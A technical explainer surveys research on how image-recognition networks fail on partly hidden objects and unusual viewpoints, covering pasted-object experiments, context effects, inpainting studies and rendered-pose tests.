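# Failures of image recognition on occluded objects and unusual viewpoints

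## What occlusion and viewpoint do to an image, and how a network labels it

Image-recognition networks can mislabel a familiar object when something covers part of it or when it is photographed from an unusual angle. In a well-known example from *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) pasted a guitar over a photograph of a monkey, and a deep network then labelled the monkey a person and the guitar a bird.

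Occlusion is the covering of an object by something in front of it, called the occluder. An object's viewpoint is the position and angle from which the camera captures it. Its pose describes the same relation from the object's side, as its position and orientation relative to the camera.

### From pixels to label scores

A colour photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional network processes this grid in layers. The first layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of learned weights. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the products. The sum is large where the pixels match the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The layer then sets negative sums to zero and, in many designs, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood,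 which makes the result less sensitive to the pattern's exact position. The output is a stack of feature maps, one per filter, that record where in the image each pattern occurs. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's maps, so it responds to combinations of patterns over a larger area.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced the strong responses in one such network back to the pixels that caused them. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, and the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. Some features in the upper layers had nothing to do with the objects. The tracing showed that one fifth-layer filter was responding to grass in the background, although the pictures that activated it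 most strongly seemed to have little else in common.

The final layers combine the features into one raw score for each label on the network's list. During training, a program feeds in labelled photographs and repeatedly adjusts all the weights so that the right label scores higher. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so it can use any pattern that helps to separate the labels.

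The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 of them. It turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The resulting vectors pass through layers of self-attention, where each one takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the others. Opposite corners of the image can therefore exchange information in the first layer, while a convolutional network combines distant regions only in later layers. The network computes the label scores from one extra vector, which passes through the same layers and collects information from the patches.

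Convolutional networks are built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from examples, so it needs more training data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers on the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet challenge, the transformers were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. With 14 million to 300 million images, they matched or beat the convolutional networks. Neither design has solid objects built in, so both have to learn from flat pictures whatever they capture about depth, the far sides of objects, and one object standing in front of another.

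### Classifiers, detectors and confidence scores

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, while a detector draws boxes around objects and labels each box. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector introduced by Ren, He and colleagues (2015), first computes convolutional feature maps for the entire image. A small network then slides over the maps. At each position, it starts with nine reference boxes of different sizes and proportions, adjusts their edges, and gives each an "objectness" score, which estimates whether the box contains an object. The few hundred highest-scoring boxes go on to a last stage, which assigns each one a class or rejects it as background. The sliding window is three map positions wide, but in the larger of the two networks the researchers tested, those positions drew on a region of the photograph 228 pixels across. An object's surroundings can therefore affect how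 its box is adjusted and scored.

A standard classifier always returns a label, so it fails by returning a wrong one. A detector can also draw the box around an object badly or draw no box at all. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a missed object has no confidence score, so a detector's scores don't reflect missed objects, which are some of its worst failures.

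A confidence score is the number between 0 and 1 that a network attaches to a label. A classifier usually computes it with the softmax function. If the raw scores for K labels are z_1 to z_K, the confidence in label k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)).

Suppose a classifier's only labels are person, monkey and guitar, with raw scores of 5, 3 and 1. The softmax turns these into confidences of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the evidence for every label weakened and each raw score fell by 4, the confidences would stay the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. A confidence of 0.87 therefore measures how far "person" beat the other labels, not how much evidence of a person the image contains. A classifier with no label for "none of these" must divide all its confidence among the labels it has. By default, detectors report only the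 winning label's score, as *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) notes, so a user cannot tell whether "monkey" came a close second.

A score of 0.87 means an 87% chance of being right only if the network is well calibrated. In the example given by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right. They found that a deep network of the time was substantially more confident than it was accurate. Networks have had a reputation for overconfidence ever since, but it is now partly out of date. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that early vision transformers were better calibrated than older convolutional networks. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found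 that three newer networks are right more often than their scores suggest on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Hekler and colleagues found that corrupted or unusually difficult images generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in the networks they tested. The older networks became extremely overconfident, while in the newer ones the shift largely cancelled out their initial underconfidence. Rescaling the scores using ordinary photographs did not reliably help, and it left one of the newer networks worse calibrated on the most heavily corrupted images. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that detectors, too, are often poorly calibrated on images that differ from their training data. None of the test sets in the classifier studies isolates occlusion or viewpoint, so these studies don't show how often a classifier is right when it gives a half-hidden object a score of 0.9.

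### Why occlusion and rotation differ from blur and noise

If x is the clean picture of an object and y is the picture the network receives, noise gives y = x + n, where n is a random disturbance at each pixel. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Enough noise or blur can ruin a picture, but at moderate levels every visible part of the object still affects the pixels where it would normally appear.

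Occlusion follows a different formula:

y = (1 − m) · x + m · o,

where o is the picture of the occluder and m is 1 at the pixels it covers and 0 everywhere else. Wherever m is 1, x drops out of the equation and no filter can bring it back. What replaces it is a sharp picture of something else, with features of its own that count towards other labels.

Removing evidence can be enough to change the label. Zeiler and Fergus slid a plain grey square over a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball. In most positions the top label remained "pomeranian", but when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view, it became "tennis ball". The square adds very little evidence of its own, whereas a guitar that hides part of the monkey also adds an object that people often hold in photographs.

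Wang and colleagues add that the number of ways to occlude an object grows exponentially. If an object has ten parts, and each is either visible or behind one of ten possible occluders, there are 11^10 combinations, about 26 billion, even with the same background and lighting. No collection of photographs covers them all, so a network has to generalise from the combinations in its training data. How well it does so is an open question.

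Six numbers describe an object's pose: three translations and three rotations. The translations move the object sideways, up or down, and nearer or farther. The rotations turn it about a vertical axis (changing the azimuth, the compass direction it faces), tip it towards or away from the camera (the elevation), and spin it about the line of sight (the roll). For an object at a reasonable distance, translations only shift or rescale its picture, and roll turns the picture in its own plane, so an image editor can reverse these changes. Changes of azimuth and elevation, called rotations in depth, alter which surfaces face the camera. A photograph of a bus from the front contains no pixels of its rear, and stretching or filtering the image can't supply them. To predict the rear view, a person or a network needs knowledge from outside the photograph about the shape of buses.

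A few lines of code can add noise to a million training photographs, but rotating the photographed objects in depth requires three-dimensional models, new photographs, or some way to guess the hidden surfaces. In their review *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) describe networks that surpassed people on a distortion after training on it, though the skill hardly carried over to other distortions. They also report that by 2021, networks trained on at least 14 million images came near human accuracy over a broad set of unfamiliar image types, but a gap in handling three-dimensional viewpoint remained. Every network also fell well short of people on strongly blurred images, which lack fine detail. Occlusion and rotation in depth are harder in the sense that the hidden surfaces are not in the image, but a particular network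 may still make more errors on a badly blurred photograph than on one of a slightly turned object.

### Training photographs, test photographs and shortcuts

How much a network can learn about hidden parts and odd angles depends on its training photographs, and two collections matter most for the older evidence. ImageNet has more than 14 million labelled images. Its best-known subset, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) document in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images from the photo-sharing site Flickr and from search engines. COCO is smaller, with 328,000 images, but it outlines 2.5 million individual objects of 91 types, which makes it suitable for training detectors.

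People photograph objects from some directions more often than others. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) observed that the top results of a web search for "bike" show the bicycle in profile, unobstructed and near the centre of a tidy composition. They call this an iconic view. Iconic views reflect human perception as well as photographers' habits. *What makes an Image Iconic? (2014)* cites a classic psychological finding that people agree on the typical view of an object and recognise it faster from that view. This report uses "usual pose" for the upright, typical view in which an object most often appears in photographs.

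Both teams knew about the problem. Russakovsky and colleagues encouraged annotators to accept an image regardless of occlusion or clutter, but the annotators could only choose from what the searches returned. Lin and colleagues searched for pairs such as "dog + car", because a search for "dog" alone tends to return large, centred dogs. COCO has 7.7 labelled objects per image against ImageNet's 3.0, so it has more of the crowding that produces natural occlusion. The bias towards usual poses can reduce accuracy. In *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) describe a test in which Faster R-CNN's average precision on a computer-generated sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 (the maximum) as the camera moved around it. They suggest that the training images perhaps favoured certain viewpoints.

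Ordinary testing tends to hide such a weakness. Researchers usually split a collection of images at random, train on one part and test on the other. This is called in-distribution testing, because the test images are new but come from the same source in roughly the same proportions. If one bicycle photograph in a hundred is taken from above, a network that mislabels all of these loses about one percentage point of accuracy on bicycles. Out-of-distribution testing uses images of a kind that was rare or absent in training. The same network would score zero on a test set made up entirely of bicycles photographed from above.

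In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that "perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more ...". Shortcut learning occurs when a network learns such a rule instead of the one its designers intended.

The simplest example from Geirhos and colleagues is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classifies new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers break the link between shape and location, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned where the stars were and nothing useful about their shape. The training images could not have ruled this out, since location and shape fitted them equally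 well. The network's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network could not have taken this particular shortcut.

A broad reading of the definition covers any network that passes the usual test but fails on odd poses or half-hidden objects, so calling the failure a shortcut doesn't explain it. The term helps explain the failure when someone can name the cue, such as location here, and show that the errors appear when that cue no longer predicts the right answer.

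## Experiments that paste objects into photographs

Wang and colleagues made two more composites like the one in which the network labelled the monkey a human and the guitar a bird. When they pasted a motorbike in front of a monkey, the network again labelled the monkey a human. When they pasted a bicycle there instead, the network made the same mistake and also labelled the handlebar a bird.

They attribute the errors to context, meaning the scenery and other objects that usually accompany an object. The network had presumably never seen a monkey with a guitar, but it had seen people with musical instruments and birds in jungles, so the guitar would have suggested a person and the jungle a bird. Yuille and Liu, who reprint the figure, blame the limited size of image collections, which show any object in only a few settings. Their example is early captioning data in which giraffes always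 appeared with trees. Programs trained on these data left the giraffe out of the caption when a picture had no trees, even if it was the most prominent thing there.

Context from the guitar is a plausible explanation for the changed label, but the composites don't test it. The guitar also hid the pixels behind it, and their loss could have changed the label instead. A grey patch with the guitar's outline would have helped to separate the two effects. Some reliance on context is reasonable, since a guitar makes it more likely that the figure behind it is a person. Three chosen pictures show that the failure can happen, but not how often. The same paper measures errors behind pasted occluders, but for finding vehicle parts such as wheels.

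### An elephant in a living room

*The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) tested object detectors by cutting an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasting it at various positions in a photograph of a living room. A version of Faster R-CNN, one of the strongest detectors of the time, missed the elephant at several positions and labelled it a chair at another. The pasted elephant also affected how the detector handled other objects in the room. It stopped detecting a cup and a book, and changed its label for a chair to "couch".

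They then repeated the procedure with random pairs of photographs, moving an object from one across the other in steps of 10 pixels, typically producing about a thousand images per pair. The five detectors, all trained on COCO, were two versions of Faster R-CNN, two of Mask R-CNN (which also outlines each object) and the small, fast SSD MobileNet. In a photograph of hot dogs, a pasted keyboard made the strongest detector label one partly covered hot dog as both a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard in a different place, the detector labelled another hot dog as a teddy bear. The team sorted the images by how many new labels appeared, so the printed examples are among the more striking.

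For the error rates, they used 29 photographs and steps of 5 pixels. At each position they paired the boxes from the edited photograph with those from the original, allowing a pair only if the labels agreed. The overlap of two boxes is the area they share divided by the area they cover together. The score for a position is

S = (sum of the overlaps of all pairs) / max(n′ − 1, n),

where n is the number of boxes in the original and n′ the number in the edited version. Subtracting 1 avoids a penalty for detecting the pasted object itself. A score of 1 means that the other detections stayed exactly as they were, and a position counts as affected if S falls below a chosen threshold. Rosenfeld and colleagues report these shares of affected positions:

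| Positions counted | S below 0.5 | S below 0.95 | S below 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| All, with labels ignored in pairing | 15.9% | 52.6% | 75.5% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any other object | 6.7% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no other object | 4.5% | 9% | 22.4% |

Most of the effect came from the pasted object covering other objects. At the loosest of these thresholds, the share of affected positions falls from about one in five to one in twenty-two when the pasted object touches no other object. Changed labels account for about a quarter of the affected positions at that threshold, but almost none at 0.99, where a slightly shifted box is enough for a position to count as affected.

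If a detector stops detecting one of ten objects and the other nine boxes don't move, S is 0.9, so the position counts as unaffected at the 0.5 threshold. At the 0.95 threshold, losing one object makes the position count as affected in any picture with fewer than twenty objects. Serious errors among untouched objects therefore probably occurred at between 4.5% and 9% of positions in these photographs. That is much rarer than you would guess from the living-room pictures, but still surprising for objects whose own pixels had not changed. The paper gives no corresponding rate for how often the detectors missed the pasted object itself.

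### How one object can disturb another

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that most of these errors come from what they call feature interference. A detector such as Faster R-CNN labels a box by pooling the features inside it, and the box usually includes some background and often part of another object. Each feature's receptive field, the region of the photograph that it draws on, can also extend well beyond the box.

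In one picture tested with another detector, YOLOv3, pixels both inside and outside an object's bounding box affected its label. The detector had labelled a partly visible cat a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the cat's box left the label unchanged, but also blacking out the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat changed it to "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed it to "dog".

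Errors might also spread through non-maximum suppression, a step in many detectors. A detector typically proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object, and this step keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes the others. If the elephant hides object A and A's box disappears, a weaker box B that A's box used to suppress may survive and suppress a third box. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that such a chain could reach objects far from the elephant, but they didn't test this.

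Unfamiliar combinations of objects might also explain the errors, because the COCO images used to train a detector may not include an elephant with books. To check this, the team copied objects to new positions within their own photographs, and errors still appeared. A cow's foot was labeled a remote control when it was near a television, and the bottom of a partly hidden plant was labeled a handbag or a cup when a person's hand was nearby. These labels fit the surroundings, so context probably contributed to the errors even though both objects came from the same photograph.

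If interference from neighbouring features causes these failures, a nearby object should disrupt detection more than a distant one. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, pasted a bird into 50 COCO photographs where it overlapped no existing object, and checked whether the other detections changed. Across eight detectors, they changed in 17% of the images when the bird was close to an existing object and in 10% when its position was random. This supports feature interference, but non-maximum suppression could also explain the difference, since it too acts mainly between neighbours.

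Rosenfeld and colleagues propose a remedy based on research on biological vision. After a first pass through the network, signals would travel back down and weaken the features around the object of interest before a second pass. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* says the networks lack people's ability to notice that a scene is confusing and take a second glance.

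### Whether the editing causes the errors

Detectors may be reacting to how artificial the pasted images are. Rosenfeld and colleagues copied the pixels without blending them, and they acknowledge that the abrupt edges may be unlike any in the training photographs. The pasted object can also have the wrong size or lighting for the scene, and an elephant in a living room is not representative of ordinary photographs. Models tend to rank in the same order on artificial and real occluders, but that doesn't show that their error rates match.

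Wang and Su designed their main experiment to keep object sizes and scenes plausible. Their program chose a similar-looking object of a kind already present in the photograph, resized it to the average for its kind, and inserted it. In 38,345 of 292,206 images (13%), the detections of the other objects changed. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 15.6% across the eight detectors, four of which were commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Random insertions would probably cause errors less often, because the program searched for errors by placing objects near others and reusing placements that had already caused errors.

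Their evidence that the images look natural is weaker. They compared the overall pattern of edge directions before and after inserting an object and found an overlap of 98% to 99%, but a small object hardly affects that figure, even if its outline is crude.

A better control would keep the editing the same and vary only the factor being tested. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) comes close to this. The researchers tested five detectors, including the older Faster R-CNN and the more recent YOLO26M, RF-DETR and D-FINE. They cut an object out of a photograph, filled the hole with plausible background, and pasted the object elsewhere in the same photograph. The detectors kept 94% of their average precision on the moved objects. When the researchers instead rotated an object within the picture plane, the detectors missed almost twice as many objects as before, and average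 precision fell to 57% of its original level. The cutting and pasting were the same in both tests, so editing alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference, although the two sets of photographs overlapped only partly at best.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also placed objects on new backgrounds. They trimmed the fringe of old background from each object, softened its edges, partly matched its brightness to the new scene and blurred it slightly. Changing these blending steps did not alter the main trends. In photographs with a single object, the number of misses rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector, while false detections fell by a third or more. Wang and Su had similarly found that the errors they inspected by hand were all missing or spurious detections, never wrong labels on existing objects. Detectors in these experiments thus typically fail by overlooking an object.

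To find out how much the background mattered, Zlotnikov and colleagues scored each pairing of an object o with a type of scene p by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) · P(p))] / (−log₂ P(o, p)).

Here P(o, p) is the share of images that show the scene and contain the object, P(o) is the share that contain the object, and P(p) is the share that show the scene. The score is at most 1, and it is 0 if the object and scene occur together as often as they would by chance. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

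The researchers then counted how often a detector proposed any box that fitted the object, even one with a confidence score as low as 0.01. This happened 22.5% less often than in the original photographs on the fifth of backgrounds that suited the object least, but only 3.6% less often on the middle fifth. Since every background involved the same pasting, this suggests that pasting alone does little harm and that an unsuitable background does much more. When there was a fitting box, its score hardly changed, so lowering the confidence threshold would recover only some of the missed objects. YOLO26M doesn't use non-maximum suppression, so that step can't explain its errors.

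The best-matched backgrounds produced a drop of 9.9%, which is surprising if familiar settings help recognition. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about how an object looks in its usual setting, and that a pasted object only partly meets them. Wrong lighting or scale would then matter most in these scenes, so the objection that the images are artificial still partly applies.

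### Objects drawn by image generators

An image generator can draw a new object into a photograph and blend it with its surroundings, a technique called inpainting that avoids the hard outline of a cut-out. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used inpainting to replace real objects lying on roads, then tested open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt names. The generated objects were about as hard to detect as the real ones for Grounding DINO, which missed 16% of the generated objects and 14% of the real ones when given the prompt "object". They were much harder for YOLO-World, which missed 49% of the generated objects and 26% of the real ones with its best prompt, "object on the street".

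Mütze and colleagues then generated objects at 2,000 random positions in each of several street scenes. The positions where detectors missed the object formed clusters, even when the object was always a robot, and the location of the clusters varied with the scene, prompt and detector. Detectors can therefore miss objects at seemingly arbitrary positions, as they missed the elephant, even in pictures without cut edges. They also tended to miss the real object in scenes where they missed many generated ones, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.61.

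High miss rates on generated objects are hard to interpret without such a comparison. Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, had people check 1,000 edited COCO images. Of the objects they judged successfully drawn, YOLOv8x found 68%, YOLOv11x 51% and Grounding DINO 39%. The misses may be due to poor drawings, strange settings or weak detectors, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

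Merlo, Takmaz and colleagues (2025), in *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)*, included the missing control, in which an image generator replaced an object in a photograph with another of the same kind. They asked vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can answer questions about a picture, to name the object in a marked region. The models were right about 80% of the time for both the original objects and the same-kind replacements, so editing alone did not visibly reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the replacement was a different kind of object that suited the scene, and to about 40% when it suited the scene less. Most of the drop came with the change to a different kind of object, perhaps because some kinds are harder to draw or to name. Only the last ten points or so were associated with how well the object suited the scene.

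A further test by Merlo and colleagues better isolates the effect of the surroundings. They covered everything around the object with random noise. The more noise they added, the better the models became at naming objects that didn't belong in the scene. The object and its edges stayed the same, so the scene must have been misleading the models.

*Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) describes an even simpler control for a different task, finding an object that didn't fit the geometry of a scene. The researchers removed the object, filled the gap and pasted the same object back unchanged. The models picked it out no more often than in the untouched photograph, so traces of editing weren't helping them find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues didn't run this kind of test with the elephant, which would have shown directly how much harm the cut edges did.

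### Out-of-place objects in unedited photographs

The other way to answer the objection is to look for the same errors in unedited photographs. Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted 36,335 objects in COCO photographs by how well each suited its scene. For the worst-suited fifth, average precision was 23% to 35% lower than for the middle fifth, depending on the detector, and misses were 29% to 66% higher. The best-suited fifth again did slightly worse than the middle. Objects in odd places may also be smaller or partly hidden, so these figures don't isolate the effect of context as well as the edited images do, but they show that pasting isn't the only cause of the pattern.

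Vision-language models have similar trouble. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, whether certain objects were present in COCO photographs. On 50 ordinary questions, the models scored between 96 and 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. The researchers then asked about other objects that were either present but unexpected or absent but expected in the same photographs, and the scores fell to between 58 and 61. Guessing would score about 50. In one photograph GPT-5 missed a train in an office, and in another it reported a ball on a baseball field that had none.

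Li and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the fall because the photographs were identical. But the questions were about different objects, and an unexpected object may also be harder to see. In their larger test of 2,000 questions, GPT-5 scored 79, about the same as the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. For the questions about objects that were present, the researchers chose smaller objects in each photograph that GPT-5 had rated unlikely when given a list of the larger ones. Because this selection relied on GPT-5's own ratings, its score is weak evidence of how often it would overlook an object in everyday use.

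A model may also detect an object without mentioning it in its answer. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) overlaid a translucent disc or a yellow star on medical images and asked four vision-language models to count the pairs of ribs. Neither OpenAI model ever mentioned the disc, and the model that mentioned it most often did so 70% of the time. When told to describe everything, including anything unexpected, the models reported the disc in 67% to 96% of cases. An object detector can't be given a new instruction in this way, so its failure to draw a box around an elephant can't be compared directly with a vision-language model's failure to mention an object.

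## Experiments that rotate three-dimensional models

Researchers can use a renderer, a program that draws pictures of three-dimensional computer models, to turn a model to any angle while keeping the background and lighting fixed. They also know the model's exact pose in every picture. Pasting an object into a new scene, by contrast, changes its surroundings but not the angle from which it is seen.

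### Random poses of 30 objects

Alcorn, Li and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018). They bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 most realistic, each from a different ImageNet class. Twenty were vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire engine, and the other ten included a traffic light, a park bench and an umbrella. They used a plain grey background so that the scenery gave no clues. The main network was Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier from Google that labelled 77.45% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs correctly.

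To check that the network could recognise rendered objects at all, they drew each one from 36 common views. The object stood upright at one of three distances and turned about its vertical axis in steps of 30 degrees. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these pictures correctly.

They then let all six pose numbers vary. For each object, a program randomly chose three rotation angles from the full circle, a depth, and a position in the frame. It did this a million times under each of three lighting settings. For the median object, Inception-v3 labeled 3.09% of the pictures correctly. Its accuracy was lowest for the jeep, at 0.29%, and highest for the umbrella, at 49.88%. Even counting only errors with a confidence above 0.7, the median object received 240 different wrong labels.

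Random sampling finds errors but can't aim for a particular one. Alcorn and colleagues therefore also searched for the pose w that maximised f_t(R(w)), where R(w) is the rendered picture and f_t is the network's confidence in a chosen wrong label t. Their renderer supplied no derivatives, so they estimated them by finite differences. The program nudged each pose number w_i up and down by a tiny amount and measured the effect on the loss L, which is low when confidence in the wrong label is high:

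∂L/∂w_i ≈ [L(w_i + h/2) − L(w_i − h/2)] / h, with h = 0.001.

It then moved the pose slightly in the direction that lowered L and repeated this 100 times. The targets were the 50 most frequent wrong labels for each object. The median success rate was 92%, compared with 78% for a random search.

The researchers also tested how sensitive the network was to small changes in pose. They took 100 poses per object that the network had labelled correctly, then gave one pose parameter at a time a new random value, 100 times each. Changing the pitch, which tips the object, caused an error 83% of the time, and changing the sideways position did so 42% of the time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees in pitch, 9 in roll and 10 in yaw (rotation about the vertical axis). The smallest sideways shift that caused one was typically 2 pixels.

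These are the nearest errors found in 100 tries, so they don't show that an 8-degree turn usually changes the label. The starting poses were random ones that the network classified correctly, and many may already have been close to the limit of what it could recognise.

### What the 3% figure measures

The 3.09% figure covers all the poses in a range the researchers chose, and it greatly overstates how often the network would fail on everyday photographs. Depth varied over 28 units, whereas the common views placed the object 4 to 8 units from the camera. An object four times as far away covers a sixteenth of the area, so many random pictures showed a tiny object. Only the object's centre had to stay within the frame, so the frame could cut off much of a nearby object. Random rotations also often show the underside of a vehicle, or an end with few distinctive features. A person might not be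 able to tell a minivan from a minibus from such an angle either, yet ImageNet treats them as different classes. Without human scores on the same pictures, there is no way to tell how many were recognisable.

Distance and cropping can't be the whole explanation. Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random search on five balls, three of them soccer balls, and Inception-v3 was wrong in only 4% or 5% of the soccer ball pictures. A soccer ball looks much the same from every side, so these pictures varied in distance and position but hardly in visible shape. The network classified them correctly at nearly all the distances and positions in the range, at least for an object with such a distinctive pattern. It was wrong about the volleyball and the ping-pong ball nearly half the time, but many of those labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball".

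The researchers also tested whether the errors carry over to other networks. For each object, they took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9. AlexNet, an older classifier, mislabelled 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, mislabelled 99.4%. The detector YOLOv3, trained on COCO, failed on 75.5% of the poses for the 13 objects it could be expected to detect.

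The AlexNet figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses and would have failed on nearly any selection. The YOLOv3 result is more informative because the detector was right on 81% of a sample of poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and confidently, but on only 24.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had got wrong. The networks tend to fail on the same pictures, though often with different labels. Only 27.7% of ResNet-50's wrong labels matched Inception-v3's.

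The failures also occur in real photographs. Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, and rendered their own three-dimensional models in matching poses. The network also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders matched to photographs that looked unlike typical ImageNet pictures. Because the photographs were chosen for being mislabelled, this result supports the realism of the renders but gives no error rate for ordinary photographs.

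### Training on the mislabelled poses

Alcorn and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by adding mislabelled pictures to the training data. They added 30 new classes to ImageNet, one per object, each with 1,300 renders that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled, and trained an AlexNet on the combined set. The error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on new random poses of the same 30 3D models, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on seven other 3D models from the same classes.

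The network had learned to recognise particular models in almost any pose, but this helped little with other models of the same kind, for reasons examined in later training experiments. Even the 6.7% figure may make the network look more capable than it was because, as Alcorn and colleagues point out, the network could have used the grey background to tell renders from photographs. It would then only have had to distinguish 30 objects, perhaps by features unrelated to their shape. They suspected that training on many more models would improve the result for new objects, but could not test this because no large enough collection of high-quality models was available.

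### One rotation at a time

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, avoided the problem of tiny and cropped objects by keeping each of 17 models near the centre of the picture at a fixed size. They used only models that ResNet-50 labelled correctly more than 90% of the time when they were within 10 degrees of upright. They turned each model about one axis at a time in steps of 2 degrees, against two natural backgrounds and a grey one, and left out rotations that produce ordinary views, such as turning a truck to show its other side.

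All 38 networks tested were less accurate on the unusual poses than on the upright ones, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points, with an average drop of 29.5 points. This is far less than the fall from 83% to 3% in the earlier experiment. The networks were newer, but the pictures were also easier, so the difference between the two results doesn't measure four years of progress.

In the study, networks trained on more images generally did better. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained with 300 million images, had the smallest drop. Networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images did slightly worse. Abbas and Deny point out that the Noisy Student training included artificially rotated and sheared images, while the Instagram training used only cropping and flipping.

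Every network did worst when the object was rotated 90 degrees in depth, and accuracy recovered somewhat as the rotation approached 180 degrees, possibly because an upside-down truck still shows its side, while a truck tipped by a quarter turn may show only its roof or underside. Rotations within the picture plane were slightly easier for most networks.

People would make some of these errors too. A hammerhead shark is hard to identify when its head is hidden, and a jeep seen from below could be almost any car. But the best network also labelled a cannon as a harp or a guillotine, which a person would probably not do. Only measuring human accuracy can show how many errors are of each kind.

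The background also affected accuracy. When an object rotated within the picture plane, the weaker networks did better if the background stayed upright, while the best ones did better if it rotated with the object. Abbas and Deny conclude that recognisable scenery helped the weaker networks and that the mismatch between object and scene hurt the best ones. An image of an upside-down truck on an upright road therefore partly tests how much a network relies on context. Consistent with their conclusion, only the best networks became more accurate when a grey background replaced the natural ones.

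Combining changes made things much worse. When the researchers rotated the objects about all three axes and also shrank them, accuracy fell by between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, the result was close to a simple product:

P(correct when rotated and shrunk) ≈ P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when shrunk).

A network that is right 80% of the time on rotated objects and 60% of the time on small ones would be right about 48% of the time on small rotated ones. This helps explain why Alcorn and colleagues found such low accuracy when they varied all six pose numbers at once.

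To test real objects, Abbas and Deny used about 10,000 images from Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a collection of videos that people made by walking around everyday things. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that mostly show the same kinds of object in their usual pose. Four networks trained on very large datasets performed nearly equally well on both.

People who film a chair by walking around it record it from every side but rarely from underneath. The 5.2-point drop therefore gives a better idea than the rendered results do of how much an ordinary change of viewpoint reduced the performance of networks in 2022. It is still only a rough guide, because video frames and web photographs differ in more than viewpoint.

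### Searches for the worst view

Suppose e(v) is 1 if a network mislabels an object from view v and 0 if it is right. The average-case error is the mean of e(v) over views sampled in a stated way. The worst-case error is the maximum of e(v) over all permitted views, so it is 1 even if the network mislabels the object from only 1% of them. The 3.09% is an average-case figure, although for an unusual set of views. The 8-degree figure is closer to a worst-case one because it comes from the smallest change that caused an error in each set of tries.

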